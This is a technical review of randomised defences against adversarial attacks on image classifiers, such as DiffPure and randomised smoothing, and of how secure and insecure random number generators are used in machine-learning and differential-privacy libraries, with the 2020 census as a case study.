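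One paper compares a classifier that draws fresh noise for each attempt with a copy that reuses one noise pattern. Let p be the probability that the first classifies an input correctly, and q the probability that the second does, which is either 1 or 0 once the pattern is fixed. The paper states that pᴺ, the probability that the first is correct on all N attempts, is at most q. This is true on average but not for every input. Suppose 100 inputs each have p = 0.99. The fixed pattern gets about 99 of them right however often the attacker tries, while fresh noise gets only about 37 right on all 100 attempts. But for an input that the fixed pattern gets wrong, q is 0 and p¹⁰⁰ is still about 0.37, so the inequality fails.

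That one failure is also permanent, so an attacker who finds it can keep using it. The comparison assumes that the attacker resends exactly the same input. An attacker who alters the image slightly before each attempt gets more chances against fixed noise too, although nearly identical images with the same noise will usually get the same answer.

Lucas and colleagues tested the effect on randomised smoothing, using 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image. They divided the copies into groups and treated each group's majority vote as one attempt. Accuracy with fresh noise fell as the number of attempts grew, even with 100 copies per vote, while accuracy with fixed noise stayed the same.

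They then asked whether randomness helps against white-box attacks. They made fixed-noise versions of three defences by resetting the seed before every prediction, and attacked both the original and the fixed-noise version of each.

- **Randomised smoothing.** The two versions were about equally robust once each vote used around five noisy copies. An attacker who knew the fixed noise did about as well as one who did not. The protection comes from voting, not from surprise.
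- **An energy-based defence.** This adds noise to an image and then adjusts the image until a network rates it as more typical of the training data. The fixed and random versions performed almost identically.
- **DiffPure.** This adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images, in the hope that the attacker's changes disappear as well. It kept 67 per cent accuracy under attack with one fixed noise pattern, 83 per cent with two alternating patterns and 88 per cent with fully random noise.

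Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness wherever possible, partly because it makes defences harder to test. Without randomness, an evaluator can take a slice through the space of images around an input and check a grid of points for errors. They tried this on a deterministic defence known to mislead gradient-based attacks. The grid search found 95 per cent of the images known to be vulnerable, while a single run of projected gradient descent found 63 per cent. On an undefended model, the grid search found 98 per cent and projected gradient descent 92 per cent. Noise would make such a search much less reliable, because a point misclassified once might be classified correctly the next time.

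### Why DiffPure is an exception

The DiffPure figures depend on what information the attack had about the noise, so the rise in accuracy with each additional noise pattern is not clear evidence that unpredictability helps. With one pattern, the attack computed its gradients on exactly the function used in the test, so it effectively had the noise. With two, the seeds alternated between predictions, and Lucas and colleagues do not say that they gave the attack the next seed. They leave the effect of knowing a fixed seed to future work.

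A rough calculation suggests that the attack made poor use of the two patterns. DiffPure classifies about 89 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, according to *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). An attacker who knew both patterns could choose to target just one. Even if the resulting images never worked against the other, average accuracy would be about 78 per cent, halfway between 67 and 89 and lower than the measured 83 per cent. Since the patterns alternate, sending each image twice in a row would also guarantee that the targeted pattern is used once.

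To test how much knowing the noise helps an attacker, Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the exact random values that the defence would use. They noted that this could happen in practice if the attacker knew the pseudorandom seed. They tested two DiffPure-type defences. The first draws noise when it blurs the image and at every cleaning step, and it lost most of its robustness only when the attacker knew all of this noise. The second draws noise only when it blurs the image, and it lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew that noise.

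Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured the gap by controlling the seed. The table gives accuracy under attack; without one, it was about 86 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 68 per cent on ImageNet.

| Noise used to build the attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh draw at each step | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Gradients averaged over several draws | 59.3% | 59.0% |
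| One fixed seed, different from the test's | 77.4% | 66.3% |
| The same seed as the test | 23.7% | 29.5% |

Against DiffPure, predicting the noise can strengthen an attack as well as save queries. Averaging finds a change that works against the typical draw, but the test uses one particular draw, and DiffPure's output depends heavily on which. Liu and Wei estimate that the internal noise affects the cleaned image about 170 times as much as small changes to the input do. The best attacks for two different seeds had a correlation of only 0.08, and an attack that averaged over draws had a correlation of 0.17 with the best attack for a given seed.

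The same experiments cast doubt on the idea that DiffPure removes the attacker's changes, because cleaned images ended up further from the originals than the attacked images had been. But when the noise was held fixed, cleaning shrank the differences between neighbouring images to about a quarter of their size. Liu and Wei attribute the 23.7 per cent robustness that remains to this shrinking. The robustness above that level came from the attacker not knowing which noise would be drawn.

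Attackers can weaken a randomised defence without knowing its noise by averaging over many random draws. DiffPure, which cleans images by adding noise and then removing it, was originally reported to keep 70.64 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. *ADBM* (2024) computed gradients through the whole cleaning process, averaged them over many draws, and reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 45.83 per cent. Liu and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 69.0 to 56.0 per cent by averaging ten draws per step, and to 48.9 per cent with 20 draws and ten times as many steps. The strongest attack took eight graphics cards about a week on 1,024 ImageNet-sized images, or about 1.3 hours of one card's time per image. An attacker who knew the noise would need one draw per step instead of 20.

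An attacker who can resubmit an image can also get round unpredictable noise by trying repeatedly. In Liu and Wei's CIFAR-10 test, attacks built for the wrong seed still reduced accuracy from 85.8 to 77.4 per cent, turning about one correct answer in ten into an error. If every image had that same chance of being misclassified on each try, 20 submissions would produce at least one error for about 87 per cent of images. The real figure is probably lower, because some images are much harder to attack than others. Still, unpredictable noise protects best when the attacker gets only one try, as when a security camera photographs a face at a gate.

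A predictable seed could therefore do real harm to DiffPure, but none of these experiments recovered one. An attacker would first have to recover the seed by the methods described earlier, and would also need to know how many random numbers the server had already used for other people's requests. A cryptographically secure generator with a secret seed prevents this just as well as a hardware generator.

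### Noise fixed by a secret key

A defender can keep the noise unpredictable and still stop attackers from averaging it out over identical queries by fixing the seed for each input, as in the variant that Wang and colleagues analysed. One way is for the server to seed a secure generator with a keyed hash of the input, a scrambled value that nobody can calculate without a secret key. In the first example, the noise would then stay at 0.5 after 100 identical queries, and a failed attempt would fail again each time it was repeated.

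Here a pseudorandom generator has an advantage over a hardware one, because the server would have to store the hardware generator's noise. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the noise takes about 600 kilobytes, so a million different images would need 600 gigabytes. Storing a short hardware seed for each image would save most of the space, but a pseudorandom generator would then have to produce the noise from the seed.

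The scheme fits Kerckhoffs's principle, which Sethi and colleagues cite against defences that rely on obscurity. Under this principle, designers should assume that the attacker knows how the system works, and here only the key is secret. The developer can also test whether the model's security depends on the key by attacking the defence using the key, as Lucas and colleagues' argument for deterministic testing would suggest. If the model collapses, as DiffPure largely does, its security depends on the key.

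The main weakness is that an attacker can average over slightly different images. Changing one colour value by one step out of 255 hardly affects the model's true score, but it changes the hash and so produces unrelated noise. Averaging over 100 such near-copies brings the noise back down to about 0.05. Black-box attacks vary their inputs anyway. The noise on different images behaves like fresh noise to anyone without the key, so the scheme improves on fresh noise only when an attacker resends exactly the same image.

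Rounding the image before hashing it does not solve this problem. If the server rounds colour values down to multiples of 16, about one value in eight is next to a boundary, and changing it by one step alters the hash. A 224-by-224 image has about 150,000 colour values, so the attacker has nearly 19,000 such changes to choose from. The server could instead look for clusters of similar queries, but it would have to store past queries, and an attacker could spread its own over time and across many accounts.

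ADS-C, a related design from July 2026, is meant to counter a different threat, in which outsiders train a copy of a classifier on the probabilities it returns. For each input, the system shifts these probabilities in a direction that should mislead the copy, but never far enough to change the top answer. In tests, copies trained on the altered probabilities were 17.4 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-100 and 29.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, while the original classifier lost no accuracy. The defence did not reduce the accuracy of copies trained only on the top answers.

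The shift depends on the input and a small hidden model, not on keyed noise, so repeated queries return identical answers. An optional version applies the full, unlimited shift to randomly selected inputs, using a fixed seed for the selection so that repeated queries still return identical answers. Ullah and Khojasteh argue that an attacker can undo any defence that draws fresh randomness for each query by repeating queries, and that their own defence is immune to this. The argument covers only exact repeats. Their simulated attacker sent each image once, and they leave for future work a formal analysis of attackers who try to estimate and subtract the shift.

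### Noise from the hardware itself

Some defences take their noise from the hardware that runs the model. *Using Undervolting as an On-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (2021) lowers a processor's supply voltage until the processor makes errors, and uses those errors to detect adversarial inputs. The paper reports detecting more than 90 per cent of them for a variety of attacks. It also reports that the method is robust even against attackers who know about the defence, and attributes this to the randomness of each device's errors.

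The detection rate does not show that the physical source matters, because errors with the same distribution might work just as well if an algorithm generated them. To find out, researchers would have to measure how often each kind of error occurs, reproduce the errors in software with a secure generator, and run the same attacks on both versions, allowing the attacker the same number of draws in each case. No such comparison seems to have been published for undervolting or for analogue hardware, whose electrical noise slightly changes each calculation.

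By the substitution argument given earlier, no feasible attack should do noticeably better against the software version than against the hardware, if the software copies the hardware's errors accurately. That may be difficult because hardware errors can depend on temperature and on the numbers the chip is processing, so independent random errors at the same average rate would not be a fair substitute.

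If a chip tends to make the same errors on the same inputs, those errors act more like a secret key built into the device than like fresh noise. Repeated queries would then be less useful to an attacker, as with keyed noise, and the key could be hard to copy. But the owner could not choose the key or replace it after a leak, and an attacker who had the device could measure its errors directly. The undervolting paper also reports that the method's effectiveness varies between devices, so a developer would have to test it on each type of chip.

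## What machine-learning libraries use, and what secure randomness costs

Most developers use the random numbers their software supplies by default. Prabhu and colleagues published a survey of these defaults in February 2026. PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX are general frameworks for building models, and Keras is a simpler interface that runs on top of them. Opacus, TensorFlow Privacy, JAX Privacy and IBM's diffprivlib add differential privacy.

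| Library | Default generator | Default seed | Secure option |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | MT19937 on the main processor, Philox on graphics cards | Operating system; system time on 32-bit Windows | None |
| TensorFlow | Philox | Operating system | None |
| JAX | ThreeFry | The user must supply one | None |
| Keras | That of the framework beneath it | The fixed string "global_seed" | None |
| TensorFlow's version of Keras | TensorFlow's | A whole number from 1 to a billion | None |
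| NumPy | PCG64 | Operating system | None |
| Opacus | PyTorch's | PyTorch's | AES in counter mode |
| TensorFlow Privacy | TensorFlow's | TensorFlow's for DP-SGD, system time for noise added by a central server | None |
| JAX Privacy | JAX's | The user must supply one | None |
| diffprivlib | Operating system's secure generator, for privacy noise | None needed | On unless the user gives a seed |

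Fixing the weak seeds is more urgent than replacing the weak algorithms, because an attacker can search for a weak seed whatever the algorithm. Keras's weak seeds matter less than TensorFlow Privacy's clock-based seed, because Keras is not a privacy library. However, TensorFlow's documentation confirms the clock-based seed only for tree aggregation. JAX requires the user to supply a seed so that programs are repeatable. JAX Privacy does the same, so its security depends on whether the user chooses an unpredictable seed or a guessable one such as 42.

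Opacus has a secure mode, but it is off by default because it is slower. The developers recommend using the fast generator during development and the secure one for the final training run. The secure mode relies on the package torchcsprng, which had not been updated since 2021. Prabhu and colleagues had to build it from source because the supplied version did not work with current versions of Opacus and PyTorch. A team that follows the recommendation could therefore discover only at the final training run that the secure mode doesn't work.

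The table's entries for JAX Privacy and diffprivlib need qualifying. Later in 2026, Kalinin and Pagh timed JAX Privacy's sampler for whole-number Gaussian noise using bits from the operating system's secure generator (*Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy*), so at least that sampler can run on secure randomness. For diffprivlib, the table follows Holohan, who describes in detail how the library handles seeds. The survey instead marks NumPy's generators as the default, perhaps because the library uses them for everything except privacy noise.

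### Why developers want repeatable seeds

Repeatable randomness makes software easier to test. If a program gives a strange result, a developer can replay the same noise to find out whether the cause was a bug or an unlucky draw. Repeatable noise also lets other researchers reproduce a published experiment exactly. Holohan recommends that privacy libraries accept seeds for work on data that isn't sensitive and use a secure generator for real releases.

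An optional setting in diffprivlib separates these two uses. Without a seed, the library draws its noise from Python's secrets module, which supplies the operating system's secure random bits and cannot replay them. If the user gives an integer, the library seeds a Mersenne Twister with it. The user can also pass in an existing generator.

Passing a whole number as the seed for each call gives different results from passing a running generator. In Holohan's example, two calls that add Laplace noise to the value 1 with seed 1 both give 0.6557, because each call restarts the generator. With a running generator, the two calls give 0.6557 and 1.2482, and rerunning the whole script reproduces both. Restarting would be unsafe in a real release, because if an agency published two counts with identical noise, anyone could subtract one from the other to get the exact difference between the true counts,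 without knowing the seed.

Short seeds also distort the output. A Mersenne Twister seeded with a single 32-bit number never produces 3 or 7 as its first 32-bit output. Many other values are probably missing too. If the 4.3 billion possible seeds lead more or less at random to 4.3 billion possible outputs, about 37 per cent of the outputs never occur. In 2023, scikit-learn, the machine-learning library whose conventions diffprivlib follows, still accepted only 32-bit seeds.

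A repeatable generator can have a long seed and a strong algorithm. NumPy can take a 128-bit seed from the operating system, which the developer can record to replay the run. It can also derive separate seeds from that one for programs running in parallel, so that they don't use the same noise. Some secure generators are repeatable too. Rust's standard random number generator uses a cipher called ChaCha, and its documentation recommends a related package for secure, reproducible output. Rustmax's *Module rand_chacha* explains that the same seed gives identical output on all platforms. A privacy library could use such a generator with a public seed for tests and a secret seed for real releases, erasing the secret seed afterwards.

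The US Census Bureau also tried to make its noise repeatable. According to Garfinkel and Leclerc, the first attempts failed because the software that distributed work among servers did not always distribute it the same way, and sometimes gave one job to two servers at once. The team considered tying each seed to a geographical area, but in the end it saved the noisy counts and reloaded them whenever it needed to repeat a calculation.

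### How much slower secure generators are

Holohan cites two sets of speed tests from Rust. In one, secure generators were up to 200 times slower per byte than insecure ones, and in the other the difference was only 50 per cent. The results depend on which generators the tests compare. ChaCha comes in versions with 8, 12 and 20 rounds of scrambling, and versions with fewer rounds are faster but have a smaller security margin. The tests may also be unreliable. The page behind the 50 per cent figure showed the 12-round version running slower than the 20-round one, and one of the developers agreed on GitHub that the benchmarks "probably are a little fishy".

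The hardware matters at least as much. Kalinin and Pagh used the same sampler to draw noise for 10 million numbers from secure and insecure random bits. On a CPU, sampling took 126 milliseconds with secure bits and 127 with insecure ones. On a graphics card, it took 74 milliseconds with secure bits and 3 with insecure ones, a 24-fold difference. The graphics card can generate insecure bits itself, but the secure bits came from the operating system, which runs on the CPU. The sampler uses about 2 bytes per number, so the secure bits arrived at only about 270 megabytes a second.

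A slow generator delays a program in proportion to the share of its running time spent drawing random numbers. If that share is 1 per cent, a generator that takes 200 times as long makes the whole program take about three times as long. One that takes 50 per cent longer adds half a per cent to the program's running time.

In DP-SGD, that share depends largely on the batch size. Each training step draws one noise sample per parameter, however many examples are in the batch, while gradient computation grows with the batch. Kalinin and Pagh cite 2024 experiments by Shannon Egan in which secure noise slowed training by between 74 and more than 400 per cent, with batches of 32. In their own tests, Opacus's secure mode slowed a small image network by about 6 per cent with batches of 512, and the language model BERT by about 22 per cent with batches of 1,024. If gradient computation shrank in proportion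 to the batch, the same noise would slow the image network by roughly 90 per cent and BERT by roughly 700 per cent with batches of 32. Batch size alone could therefore explain most of the gap between the two studies.

According to Kalinin and Pagh, VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model trained entirely with differential privacy, required quadrillions of Gaussian samples and petabytes of random bytes. At eight bytes per sample, one quadrillion samples would take 8 petabytes, nearly 90 times the census estimate.

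### Supplying the 2020 census

The underlying census data fits in a few tens of gigabytes, but the Census Bureau's system adds noise to every cell of its tables, including the vast majority that are zero. Each cell needs 64 random bits. There are about 8.3 million geographical areas, each with about 1.2 million cells in the table of people and 1.1 million in the table of housing. Garfinkel and Leclerc put the total at 90 terabytes of random data, but the figures they publish multiply to about 150 terabytes, so the 90 is only a rough guide.

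Garfinkel and Leclerc compared several sources of random data. Amazon's random number service returned 1,024 bytes every half second, so supplying 90 terabytes through a single connection would take about 1,400 years. Intel's RDRAND instruction could produce up to 800 megabytes a second per chip, so one chip would need 31 hours, and 20 servers with eight chips each would need about 12 minutes. Linux's generator supplied only about 200 megabytes a second per server, because all 96 cores had to share it. They estimated that 20 servers using the Linux generator would need eight hours, which the bureau considered too slow.

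The team originally planned to use RDRAND for everything, but outside reviewers objected that nobody can audit a circuit inside a chip. In June 2020, researchers published CrossTalk, an attack that lets one program read the RDRAND output of another program on the same computer. Patched chips reportedly ran the instruction at 3 per cent of its former speed, which would turn 12 minutes into about six and a half hours.

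Relying on Linux alone raised different concerns because the team could not easily confirm which version of the generator its rented servers were running, and servers copied from one master image might start with the same entropy. In 2020 the team therefore planned to run a separate AES generator on each core, seeded with a mix of bits from Intel's RDSEED instruction and from Linux. The generators work in parallel, and an attacker who could predict only one of the two sources would still not know the seed. The team could also choose how often to reseed, up to the limit set by RDSEED's speed.

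The team reached this plan after several attempts. The prototype used the Mersenne Twister. The team then reseeded it from Linux before every draw, which was too slow, and later switched to an Intel library that turned out to have several flaws. Another package for RDRAND did not check whether the instruction had succeeded. Its developer fixed the error after Garfinkel reported it in July 2020.

### Changing a library's randomness from outside

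Developers of open-source libraries may not have time to fix every weakness, so Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGuard, a tool that changes how a library generates random numbers without editing its code. It first searches the source code for the basic random functions, such as those that draw Gaussian samples or shuffle a list, and traces every function that depends on them. When the program runs, RNGGuard replaces the basic functions with its own versions. Python allows this replacement in memory, so the user only has to load RNGGuard before the other libraries.

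In its static mode, the tool supplies a seed from the operating system wherever the program has not set up its own generator, and uses a secure generator for privacy noise. These changes slowed private training on CIFAR-10 by 16.5 per cent and increased the time for ordinary training from 15 to 22 seconds per pass through the data.

The dynamic mode tests random numbers as the program uses them. It checks whether each sequence of 100 numbers follows the expected distribution and warns if the p-value is below 0.01. Prabhu and colleagues report that this made private training 650 per cent slower. Their more detailed timings suggest a larger slowdown, with one pass taking 571 seconds instead of 55. Letting training continue during the tests reduced this to 374 seconds, and also limiting the tests to every tenth sequence reduced it to 108 seconds, still about twice the original time.

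Live testing adds little security for this overhead. Perfectly random noise fails 1 per cent of the tests, so a long run would produce many false warnings. With 100 samples, the test for Gaussian noise gives a warning only if the observed share of samples below some value differs from the expected share by at least about 0.16. One of the subtler attacks by Dahiya and colleagues makes every fifth negative sample positive, which shifts the share below zero by only 0.1. The test would usually miss this, although over a long run it would give more warnings than for random noise. RNGGuard detected a cruder attack, which replaced Gaussian starting weights with uniform ones.

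No test of this kind can detect a guessable seed. RNGGuard's static mode removes guessable default seeds with much less overhead, but an attacker who can alter a library may be able to replace RNGGuard's functions in the same way that RNGGuard replaced the originals.

### Using fewer secret bits

Another way to reduce the overhead is to use less secret randomness. Kalinin and Pagh's dithered Gaussian mechanism publishes only points on a coarse grid and uses just enough secret bits to choose one. For example, if the true count is 10,001, the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 10 and the grid points are 10 apart, the mechanism usually chooses among a few points near 10,001, which takes only a few secret bits.

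1. The program draws a random offset, say 3, and shifts the grid by that amount. The possible answers are now 9,993, 10,003, 10,013 and so on.
2. It calculates how likely the noisy count would be to round to each point. The count rounds to 10,003 if it falls between 9,998 and 10,008, which has probability Φ(0.7) − Φ(−0.3), or 0.376. Lower answers have a total probability of 0.382, so 10,003 occupies the stretch from 0.382 to 0.758 on a line from 0 to 1.
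3. It draws secret bits, each of which halves the line. If the first two are 1 and 0, the remaining interval runs from 0.5 to 0.75. This lies entirely within the stretch for 10,003, so the program publishes 10,003. If the interval crossed a boundary, the program would draw more bits.

The offset can be public because, once it is fixed, the published number has the same distribution as an ordinary noisy count rounded to the grid, so it is at least as private as the count before rounding. The offset only stops the rounding from consistently pushing answers up or down. In model training, two public random numbers set the offsets for all the parameters.

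The bits in the third step have to stay secret. An attacker who knew them could narrow the true count to a range of width 10, and could tell a count of 10,000 from 10,001 about one time in ten.

When the grid spacing equals the noise's standard deviation, rounding increases the standard deviation of the total error by about 4 per cent. Each published number then has less than 2.7 bits of entropy, however large the noise is. The program uses about 2 random bytes per number because drawing one bit at a time would be inefficient. JAX Privacy's sampler for whole-number noise uses about 40 bytes per number.

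Kalinin and Pagh trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 and adapted BERT to classify film reviews. The table shows how much longer training took than with ordinary, insecure Gaussian noise, calculated from their average running times.

| Noise | Image network | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Dithered Gaussian, secure | 3% | 7% |
| Opacus secure mode | 6% | 22% |
| Whole-number Gaussian, secure | 50% | 223% |

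Accuracy with dithered noise stayed within about one percentage point of accuracy with ordinary noise. The 3 per cent figure is uncertain, because each average covers three runs and some of the image network's times varied by much more than that. The method is still vulnerable to timing attacks. It also doesn't yet work well for systems where many devices each add a share of the noise, because dithered noise cannot easily be split into shares.

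### How few random bits privacy needs

Canonne, Su and Vadhan began the theoretical study of how few random bits differential privacy needs. According to *Efficient derandomization of differentially private counting queries* (Ghentiyala, 2025), they proved that a single reasonably accurate private count needs close to one random bit on average, but that the number of bits for d counts can grow as slowly as log d. Their method was too slow to use, so Ghentiyala designed an efficient one.

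Ghentiyala's method rounds so coarsely that the noise seldom affects the result. Suppose the noise is always between -50 and 50. The program adds one shared random shift to all the counts and rounds each down to a multiple of 5,000. A count of 12,001 after the shift will round to 10,000 whatever the noise is, so the program doesn't need to draw any. But a count of 14,980 could round to 10,000 or 15,000, so the program has to draw noise for it. On average, the program needs noise for at most two counts in 100, but each published count can be wrong by about 5,000.

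*Overcoming the Randomness-Utility Trade-off in Answering Differentially Private Linear Queries* (Ghentiyala, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) showed that using fewer random bits need not reduce accuracy in this way. Its algorithm divides the space of possible answers into cells so that only a few lie close to any given point. It chooses a cell with a probability that falls exponentially with the cell's distance from the true answer, then publishes a fixed point in that cell. The number of random bits still grows only as log d, and the error is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. This algorithm isn't efficient either, but a second version is, with error that grows at the same rate as that of ordinary Laplace noise.

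The new algorithms use so few bits that an attacker might try every pattern, as is easily done with 32-bit seeds. But they give every possible result nearly the same probability under neighbouring datasets, so the attacker would find patterns that could have produced the result from either dataset.

If such methods became practical, hardware generators could supply enough true randomness even for very large releases. The base-2 logarithm of a trillion is about 40, and a hardware generator could produce many times that number of bits almost instantly. The privacy guarantee would then hold even against attackers with unlimited computing power.

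So far, though, the results do not cover the systems that use the most randomness. The efficient algorithm by Ghentiyala and colleagues is for sets of counts in which one person may affect every count, and the error grows at least in proportion to the number of counts. In a census table, one person affects only a few cells. Ghentiyala and colleagues prove that suitable algorithms exist for cases like this but do not provide an efficient one. Model training usually allows a small δ, and there the new method's error is about √d times the best achievable with unlimited randomness, where d is the number of parameters. For a network with a million parameters, that factor is roughly 1,000.

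### Three ways to supply the noise

For now, systems that need a lot of noise have three main options.

| | Hardware alone | Secure algorithm with a hardware seed | Fast insecure algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 44 megabytes a second from a quantum card, up to 800 from RDRAND | About 200 megabytes a second from Linux's shared generator, more with one AES generator per core | More than 6 gigabytes a second on one graphics card |
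| What users must trust | The device and its manufacturer | The cipher, and at least one of the sources mixed into the seed | That no attacker will reconstruct the state |
| Repeatable | Only by storing the output | Yes, with the seed | Yes, with the seed |

The RDRAND figure overstates how much physical randomness the chip supplies, because most of RDRAND's output comes from AES. Bao and colleagues project that generating physical random bits could take far less energy, but speed is the more immediate problem for training on graphics cards.

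The secure algorithm's main disadvantage is that it is slow on graphics cards, and much of the delay in Kalinin and Pagh's tests came from generating the random bits off the card. Running a cipher on the card would avoid that delay. The torchcsprng package already does this with AES, so updating it would probably help more Opacus users than a faster physical source of randomness would.
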